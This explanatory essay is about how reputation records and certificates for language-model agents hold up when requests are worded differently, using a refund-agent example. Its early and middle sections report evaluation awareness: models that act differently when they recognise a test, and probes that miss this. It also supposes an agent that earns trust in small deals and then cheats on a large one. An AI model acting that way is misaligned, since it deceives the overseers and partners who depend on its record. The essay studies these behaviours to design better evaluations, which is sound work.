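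Individual models varied more. Presenting the situation as hypothetical raised compliance by 30 percentage points in Qwen2 7B. Of the 140 comparisons between a framing and the original request, 21 were significant when a language model judged the responses, but only one was when a program searched them for keywords. To check for noise, Nayan and colleagues ran identical harmless prompts and found an average difference of 0.14 points, though borderline harmful requests could be noisier. The framings also add information, so a changed response may be reasonable.

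Other researchers have altered models' internal activity to make them treat a prompt more like a test or more like real use. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites work in which the effect on safety-related behaviour differed in size and direction between models. Nayan and colleagues did this with Llama 3.1 8B, and the model complied with more harmful requests when pushed towards "test" and fewer when pushed towards "real use". A model that behaved well only when it treated a prompt as a test would do the opposite.

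### What internal probes cannot show about behaviour

Accurate probes do not necessarily predict what a model will do. Nayan and colleagues trained a probe on one set of prompts and tested it on reworded versions of other prompts. The probe still separated tests from real use almost perfectly, with an AUROC of at least 0.98. Yet on the same reworded prompts, Gemma 2 9B's accuracy when asked whether it was being tested fell from 57.5% to 33.8%. An evaluator who looked only at the probe would have missed this change. A probe of the refund agent could likewise give steady readings while rewording changed the agent's decisions.

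Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, compared probe scores with what six open-weight models wrote. The probes separated tests from real requests, but their scores correlated at less than 0.19 with signs of test awareness in the responses. For four of the models, the correlation was no better than for a random direction in the model's internal activity. The correlations are low partly because at least 93.9% of each model's responses showed no such signs. If 5% of responses showed them, even a probe that ranked every response perfectly would reach a correlation of only about 0.38.

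Checking what a model writes has a similar limit. The developers of the Beam model found that it mentioned being tested about as often in safety evaluations as in real traffic, except in one evaluation. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) cautions that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

### What this means for certificates

Suppose a certifier gives the refund agent 500 multiple-choice cases, all with the options "A. Approve" and "B. Refuse", and the agent gets 490 right. Like the first company's record, the certificate is weak evidence about other phrasings, because all 500 outcomes come from one format. If the agent also behaves differently when it recognises a test, the certificate could overstate or understate how accurate it is in deployment.

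The bias would matter less for partners whose real requests also look like tests. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, distinguishes signs of a test in the task from signs in the environment. If real tasks make the agent as suspicious as the test tasks do, the test can still represent real use. A rigid form that ends with "Reply APPROVE or REFUSE" closely resembles a benchmark question, so the certificate might predict the agent's response to that form better than its response to a customer's rambling email.

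A certificate can be unreliable even if its prompts are naturally worded, because the choice of cases matters too. Williams and colleagues compared two ways to predict whether a kind of misbehaviour would become more or less common with a new model. One tested the model on real prompts selected because they had caused trouble before, and the other replayed an ordinary sample of real conversations through it. When the rate of a given kind changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the selected prompts predicted the direction correctly 54% of the time and the replays 92%. Both methods used real users' words, so artificial wording can't explain the difference.

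## Ways to build a trust record that holds across phrasings

A more detailed trust record helps only if an agent's past conduct carries some information about its future conduct. Hu and colleagues dispute this in *Dissociative Identity*, where they conclude that reputation cannot work for language-model agents.

### The case against any reputation for agents

Hu and colleagues base their argument on a distinction between an agent's container and its configuration. The container is what identifies the agent to others, such as a registered name, a wallet address or the address of an online service. The configuration is the weights, system prompt, tools and memory that together produce the agent's behaviour. Ratings attach to the container, but an operator can replace any part of the configuration and keep the name. Hu and colleagues compare rating the container to giving a credit score to a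 person with dissociative identity disorder, in which several personalities share one body.

They give four main reasons why such an agent's record fails to predict its conduct:

- agents drift even when nobody reconfigures them;
- providers update models without notice;
- some models behave well in tests and differently elsewhere;
- if a base model has any chance at all of producing a behaviour, some prompt exists that will trigger it (a mathematical result that they cite).

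They conclude that an agent's reputation score is not a noisy estimate of its trustworthiness but "a systematically misleading one".

A record can mislead for these reasons, but it can still be informative. Drift and updates make old outcomes less relevant, but an evaluator who has stored the date and the model version can give those outcomes less weight. A forecast for ordinary refund requests depends on how often an ordinary partner would send a triggering prompt, and an evaluator can't infer that frequency just from knowing that such a prompt exists. In the tests by Faghih and colleagues, paraphrasing usually changed average accuracy only a little, which also counts against the claim that a record carries no information. Even 100 outcomes that count as only about four independent ones provide some evidence.

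Hu and colleagues partly concede that a language-model agent's record can be informative. They distinguish trust, which concerns an agent's commitments, from reliance, which needs only statistical regularities. They call trust impossible for language-model agents but describe reliance only as "degraded", and a trust model needs only reliance. They also propose resetting an agent's reputation whenever its configuration changes, which would be pointless if the reputation gathered between changes were uninformative.

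They reply to seven objections. Three replies concern accountability:

- Corporations have reputations without having bodies, but only because shareholders and executives bear the consequences.
- Holding operators responsible works while somebody can identify them, but fails as chains of delegation lengthen and some agents come to run without an owner.
- Marketplace reviews work because manufacturers are liable for defects and their products don't silently change.

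Three more objections concern stability. Better training may steady an agent's persona, but good behaviour remains a property of one configuration, not of the named agent. Continual learning would give agents lasting memory, but their behaviour would constantly shift. Human identity is fluid too, but nobody can copy a person, reset them or swap them for somebody else under the same name. The remaining objection is that the comparison trivialises a serious disorder. They answer that they compare problems of governance, not experiences.

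None of these replies applies to a record that stores the configuration and phrasing with every outcome. The reply about training even supports keeping such a record, since a record of a configuration can track that configuration's properties.

Hu and colleagues' argument is harder to answer when the agent or its operator is dishonest. An agent could complete thousands of small, honest transactions within hours and then cheat on a large one, all with the same configuration. They also stress that reputation normally deters bad conduct as well as predicting it, and that a model with frozen weights doesn't learn from a bad rating. More detailed records would not restore that deterrent.

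Records help when conduct is consistent. In *Epistemic Context Learning*, Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026) gave small models the answers of two peers, one that had always been right and one that had always been wrong. Qwen 2.5 3B's accuracy on programming questions rose from 50.0% to 75.7% when it had to summarise the peers' history before seeing their new answers. But the experimenters made sure the reliable peer stayed reliable. Hu and colleagues make the same criticism of RepuNet, a reputation system that succeeded in simulations where identities and configurations stayed fixed. The practical question is therefore how closely a record can approximate those conditions.

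### Weighting old outcomes by similarity

An evaluator can store the text of each request with its outcome and give more weight to outcomes from requests that resemble the new one. *Enabling Regulatory Multi-Agent Collaboration* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to store this information, in which agents sign records that contain the prompt, response, tool calls and outcome. A regulator keeps the records and places only a short fingerprint of each batch on a shared ledger. A signature proves who submitted a record, but not that the record is true. Refund requests also contain customers' personal details, so storing their full text creates a privacy risk that a count of successes avoids.

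Keeping a separate rating for each phrasing would not be enough. As *Context-dependent Trust Decisions with Subjective Logic* (2013) points out about contexts in general, a new context has no rating. Bradshaw, Rehák and colleagues, in *Representing Context for Multiagent Trust Modeling*, solve this by treating each situation as a point in a space, with one dimension for each relevant feature. The evaluator keeps trust values at a few reference points. An outcome at distance d from a reference point updates it with weight

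w = e^(−d)

so an outcome at the same point has weight 1 and an outcome at distance 2 has weight 0.135. In the simplest version, each reference value is the weighted average of all the outcomes so far. The prediction for a new situation is then a weighted average of the reference values:

prediction = Σ wᵢΘᵢ / Σ wᵢ

Here Θᵢ is the value at reference point i, and wᵢ depends on that point's distance from the new situation. The mechanism can extend most existing trust models, including FIRE.

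Suppose that the refund agent has honoured 98 of the first company's 100 forms and 14 of 20 emails that a marketplace forwarded from its customers, each in the customer's own words. The second company forwards chat messages. The evaluator puts forms and emails 2 units apart, and chat messages 0.5 from emails and 2 from forms. The calculation runs as follows:

1. The value for forms is (98 + 0.135 × 14) / (100 + 0.135 × 20), or about 0.97.
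2. The value for emails is (14 + 0.135 × 98) / (20 + 0.135 × 100), or about 0.81.
3. The weights for a chat message are 0.135 for forms and 0.607 for emails, so the prediction is (0.135 × 0.97 + 0.607 × 0.81) / 0.742, or about 0.84.

Pooling all 120 outcomes without weights would have given 0.93. But the prediction of 0.84 is probably still too high, because even at a weight of 0.135, the 100 forms count as 13.5 outcomes in the value for emails. The evaluator can correct this by first reducing the forms to their effective sample size. With an intraclass correlation of 0.25, they count as 3.9 outcomes, while the 20 differently worded emails keep their full weight. The prediction then falls to 0.74, much closer to the 70% success rate for emails.

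Another weakness is that the prediction depends only on relative distances. If a new request were equally far from forms and emails, the formula would give the same answer at a distance of 1 as at a distance of 10, even though the record would be almost irrelevant at 10. *Context-dependent Trust Decisions with Subjective Logic* avoids this by turning similarity into a measure of confidence. An evaluator could also add up the weights and consult witnesses when the total is low.

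Bradshaw and colleagues tested their mechanism in a simulation in which an aid agency hired transporters after a disaster. When a transporter's reliability depended on the type of cargo, the context-based models easily outperformed those with one general rating. The general models did slightly better when reliability was the same everywhere, because they learned faster. Learning was slower when reliability depended on three features instead of one. The amount of computation was manageable because about 12 reference points placed by a clustering method covered the data slightly better than a regular grid of 2,197.

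The mechanism also partly protects against an agent that behaves well in small deals and then cheats in a large one. If the sum at stake is one of the dimensions, a record of small refunds counts for little in judging whether to trust the agent with a large one.

The greatest weakness is the distance measure. The simulated agency did worse with a measure that overemphasised cargo type. *MITRA* (2012), a general scheme for describing trust models, notes that earlier context-based designs assumed the similarity measure was given in advance, and that an agent without one has to learn it. For text, a common choice is to convert each request into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. The system in *More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026) uses embeddings to find an agent's own most relevant past tasks. If no past task is similar enough, it uses whatever has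 worked best overall.

Prompts with similar meanings can still lead to different conduct, however. "Reply APPROVE or REFUSE" and "Reply REFUSE or APPROVE" would have almost identical embeddings, yet the order of options can change a decision. *PromptResponse* (2026) describes a 2025 benchmark on which several methods of predicting whether a model would answer a reworded question correctly all performed poorly. In *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models*, Cao, Cai and colleagues (2024) used a model's internal activity to predict which of two paraphrases would work better, and did little better than chance. Similarity weighting is therefore safer for large differences, such as between forms and emails, than for small ones. An evaluator could learn a better measure by checking which changes have previously altered the agent's conduct, but this requires outcomes under many phrasings.

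### Testing many phrasings on purpose

Ordinary trade may never produce enough different phrasings, but an evaluator can create them. The obstacle is the number of runs required. Testing 200 refund cases under 100 templates takes 20,000 runs, compared with 200 for a single template.

PromptEval, a method from Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*, reduces the cost by running a small share of the combinations and estimating the rest. It borrows a model from educational testing in which each template i has an ease θᵢ and each case j has a difficulty βⱼ:

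P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − βⱼ))

The program chooses combinations so that every template and every case appears about equally often. It then estimates all the θ and β values from the results, uses them to predict the results of the combinations it didn't run, and calculates a success rate for each template. On MMLU, the multiple-choice test, PromptEval accurately estimated how accuracy was distributed across 100 templates using only as many runs as two single-template tests. In the refund example, that would be 400 runs, with four cases for each template and two templates for each case. The estimates might be less accurate with such a small set of cases.

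The formula allows wording to matter more for borderline requests. If one template has an ease of 2 and another has an ease of 1, the predicted success rates are 98% and 95% for an easy case with a difficulty of −2, but 73% and 50% for a harder case with a difficulty of 1. The formula also implies that the better template for one case is better for every case. It therefore cannot represent a template that makes the agent more lenient on damaged goods and stricter on late deliveries, although the studies that divided up the variation found many interactions of this sort.

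PromptEval also needs a ready-made pool of templates, so its results apply only to that pool. If the evaluator writes 100 variations of a form, the method will efficiently estimate how the agent responds to forms but provide no information about how it responds to emails. As *Prompt Stability Matters* (2025) notes, PromptEval does not measure whether a prompt gives the same result when run again, so a tester still has to rerun prompts to measure the noise floor.

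Lior, Habba and colleagues (2025), in *ReliableEval*, ask how many phrasings a tester needs. They call a sample of phrasings large enough if there is at least a 90% chance that the average and variance of its scores are both within 0.01 of the values for all possible phrasings. They estimate the number by running a cheaper reference model on 100 phrasings and checking how much the results from smaller random subsets differ from those for the full 100. The number varied with both the model and the test. A small Llama model gave a safe upper limit on the number of phrasings needed for a larger one, which suggests that a pilot need not be expensive.

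A standard approximation suggests that estimating the average alone takes about 11 phrasings if success rates differ between phrasings with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, and about 68 if the standard deviation is 5 points. The method of Lior and colleagues would understate a number that high, because a subset of 68 phrasings out of 100 necessarily resembles the full set. They also treat all phrasings as equally likely, whereas a shop may receive most of its requests in a few common forms.

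Lior and colleagues criticise PromptEval for assuming that each answer is simply right or wrong, although Maia Polo and colleagues include an extension for scores on a scale. The difference between the two kinds of scoring hardly matters for refunds, because the agent either honours a valid request or doesn't.

Testers can also save money by using fewer questions or by stopping sampling early. *Generalization Is Stability, Not Accuracy* (2026) found that 16 questions were enough for a stable estimate of a model's sensitivity to five of six kinds of change, at least on TruthfulQA. *SafeLLM4SE* (2026) recommends sampling until an estimate is precise enough or the budget runs out. It applies this rule to repeated runs of one fixed prompt, but testers could also apply it to new phrasings.

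Random sampling will seldom find rare failures. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* found that a small subset of inputs caused most failures on school mathematics templates. Its method learns to draw more samples from that subset, and needed up to 156 times less sampling. Failures on refund wordings might not follow such a regular pattern. Outcomes gathered this way also need reweighting before they enter a trust record, because the tester deliberately chose requests on which the agent is likely to fail.

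### Scoring by the worst phrasing

An evaluator with results for many phrasings could judge the agent by its worst result instead of its average. This suits a company that would lose a lot from a single failure.

Cao and colleagues built a test for this purpose from a set of varied user requests. They had GPT-4 write ten paraphrases of each request, then corrected the paraphrases by hand. The score is a language model judge's estimate, in percent, of how likely a model's answer is to beat GPT-4 Turbo's. The table shows how the average worst and best scores for Llama 2 70B change with the number of wordings.

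| Wordings of each request | Worst score | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.2 | 29.2 |
| 2 | 21.0 | 37.3 |
| 5 | 14.0 | 47.6 |
| 8 | 11.2 | 52.2 |
| 11 | 9.4 | 54.9 |

Cao and colleagues consider eleven wordings sufficient because the scores level off. But the eleventh wording still lowered the worst score by about 6% of its value. Part of the decline is probably noise, but there is also no natural point to stop adding wordings. A worst score is therefore meaningful only when reported with the number and kind of phrasings used, and the same is true of the share of questions that a model gets right on every wording.

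Worst-case scoring fails if it covers every possible prompt. Hu and colleagues maintain that for each behaviour a model is capable of, some prompt can trigger it. If so, the worst score is about equally bad for every agent. The evaluator therefore has to limit the phrasings, for example to those a real customer might plausibly write.

A low quantile is often more practical than the minimum. Maia Polo and colleagues suggest the 5% quantile, the success rate that 95% of templates reach, as a measure for users with no skill in writing prompts. Unlike the minimum, it doesn't keep falling just because the tester adds templates of the same kind.

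It is also uncertain which phrasing is worst. *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation* (2026) found that the top-ranked prompt often changed from one evaluation to another, and the bottom-ranked one is probably no steadier. An operator that fixed the lowest-scoring template might be correcting a score that was low only by chance. The paper recommends choosing a template by comparing lower confidence bounds, which subtract a margin for uncertainty from each score. Cao and colleagues found almost no wordings that were the worst for all seven of their models, so a tester can't reuse a list of bad phrasings for other agents.

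A counterpart may choose its wording to get a bad result, which averages do not cover.

### Putting requests into a standard form

The shop could instead have a program rewrite every incoming request in the first company's template before it reaches the refund agent. The agent would then receive only one phrasing, so the 98 successes under that template would also apply to the second company.

If the rewriter is a language model, it may also respond differently to different wordings. But its errors are easier to find, because a tester can compare the order number, date and reason in the standard form with those in the original message. If the rewriter gets 99% of requests right and the agent honours 98% of valid requests in standard form, the whole system honours about 97% of valid requests, assuming that the two kinds of error are independent and every rewriting error leads to a refusal.

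However, rewriting a text can change its style and content. *Voice Under Revision* (2026) measured 13 features of style in personal narratives before and after three models revised them. The models changed the style about as much when told only to rewrite a text as when told to improve it. Asking them to preserve the author's voice reduced the changes but didn't eliminate them. Style may not matter for an order number, but it could matter for a disputed claim, since changing the viewpoint or vocabulary altered many verdicts in the experiments with moral dilemmas. A standard form could also omit something relevant, such as a customer's remark that the parcel was already open.

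Letting a model reword requests freely seems to be a bad idea. When Cao and colleagues had Llama 2 models rewrite their own prompts, the average score fell from 29.2 to 15.7 for the largest model and by similar amounts for the two smaller ones. These are old models, and their task was to improve the prompts rather than fill in a fixed form, which leaves less room for such damage.

Another option is to combine the model's predictions for several paraphrases, as Cao and colleagues did by averaging its next-token probabilities over all eleven wordings at every step. This raised the worst score of Llama 2 70B from 9.4 to 31.4, slightly above its usual average, but lowered the average score of the 13B model from 24.0 to 17.3. It also took several times as much computation. The worst score rose partly because the model used the same eleven wordings whichever one the user had sent. A deployed system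 would receive one wording and have to generate the others from it, so two customers with the same request could still get different answers.

The cheapest solution is to have partners enter the order number, purchase date and reason in separate fields, so that ordinary software, rather than a language model, can put them into the same prompt template every time. This works for routine refunds, but unusual cases need a free-text field, so phrasing still varies in the requests where the agent's judgement matters most.

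### Certificates that name what was tested

A certificate would be more useful if it listed the templates, the results for each template, the noise floor, the model version, the system prompt, the tools and the dates of the tests. A partner could then check whether the tests included anything like its own wording. If the certificate reported only a 98% success rate, the partner might assume that rate applied to any request.

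After testing 262 paraphrases of their moral dilemmas, Li and colleagues suitably limit their claim, writing that the result "does not establish that arbitrary rewording has no effect". However, they compared new responses to the paraphrases with existing responses to the originals, so a change in a hosted model between the two runs could look like an effect of wording. A certifier should avoid this problem by running both versions on the same day.

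Some certificates use repeated sampling. *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (2026) argues that judging a mediocre agent by one answer to a query is little better than tossing a coin, so it samples several. Conformal calibration uses labeled examples to set a limit on errors that holds for new queries of the same sort. The limit may not hold if the second company's requests come from a different source than the labeled examples, however many answers the certifier samples.

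Publishing the test prompts lets a partner judge how closely they match its own, but it also lets an operator tune its agent to do well on exactly those prompts. A certifier could publish a sample and keep the rest secret, or compare a partner's template with the secret set on request.

The certificate also has to stay attached to the configuration it was issued for. Hu and colleagues propose binding the two cryptographically, so that any change to the model, prompt, tools or memory triggers a new evaluation and resets the reputation. Certain cryptographic proofs could confirm that the configuration is unchanged while keeping it hidden, which matters to operators who keep their system prompts confidential.

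They acknowledge that this proposal has a granularity problem. If correcting a spelling mistake in the system prompt erases the record, the record may never become long enough to be useful. An agent with a memory changes after every transaction, so it could never build a reputation under a rule that counts every change. But if only a new model counts as a change, the rule would miss edits such as the three lines that xAI blamed for Grok's antisemitic posts. One compromise is to reduce the weight of old outcomes after each change, rerun the certified test, and restore the weight if the results match. The rerun would catch a large change in conduct with fairly few cases, but catching a small one would take hundreds.

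### How phrasing affects each of FIRE's sources

The FIRE trust model combines four sources of evidence and treats a source as more reliable when it has many recent and consistent ratings. Phrasing affects each source differently, so these signs of reliability can be misleading.

Direct experience is the source least affected by phrasing, because the second company's own outcomes come from its own wording. Ten of those outcomes may be more useful to it than the first company's 100. But if the company changes its template, its past outcomes become evidence from another phrasing, and FIRE would still treat them as direct experience.

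Role-based rules don't come from the agent's own outcomes, so the wording of past requests affects them only indirectly. A rule that agents from a certain supplier honour valid refunds, for example, presumably rests on somebody's experience with particular phrasings. Rules could supply a starting estimate of an agent's sensitivity to wording. Hu and colleagues cite a survey in which most agents ran on three families of models, so evidence about one agent may help with many others. The estimate would still be rough, because sensitivity also depends on the system prompt, the tools and the task.

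Certified references are the most vulnerable, because an agent that performs well with forms and badly with emails can show only references from partners that use forms. The selection could mislead even if every reference were honest. Requiring each reference to include its template would show that none of them covers emails, although it wouldn't reveal how the agent handles emails.

Witness reports are more valuable when the witnesses' phrasings differ more. Suppose five companies each send the refund agent 20 requests, and the intraclass correlation is 0.25. If all five use the same template, their 100 outcomes have an effective sample size of 3.9. If each uses its own template, the effective sample size is about 3.5 per company, or 17.4 in total. With a 98% success rate in both cases, the scaled beta formula gives a predicted probability of success on a new phrasing of 0.82 in the first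 case and 0.93 in the second.

A sixth witness with another 20 outcomes would add about 0.02 to the effective sample size if it used the common template, and about 3.5 if it used its own. An evaluator that pays for reports, or has time for only a few, should therefore ask about templates before asking about outcomes. A new template adds less if it is only a light edit of an old one.

An evaluator also needs witnesses with different templates to estimate the intraclass correlation, but TRAVOS may discount these witnesses as inaccurate. The evaluator can avoid this by checking a witness's accuracy only against outcomes from that witness's template. If one company reports a 60% success rate while the others report 98%, the evaluator can send the agent a few requests in that company's template before deciding that the company is lying.
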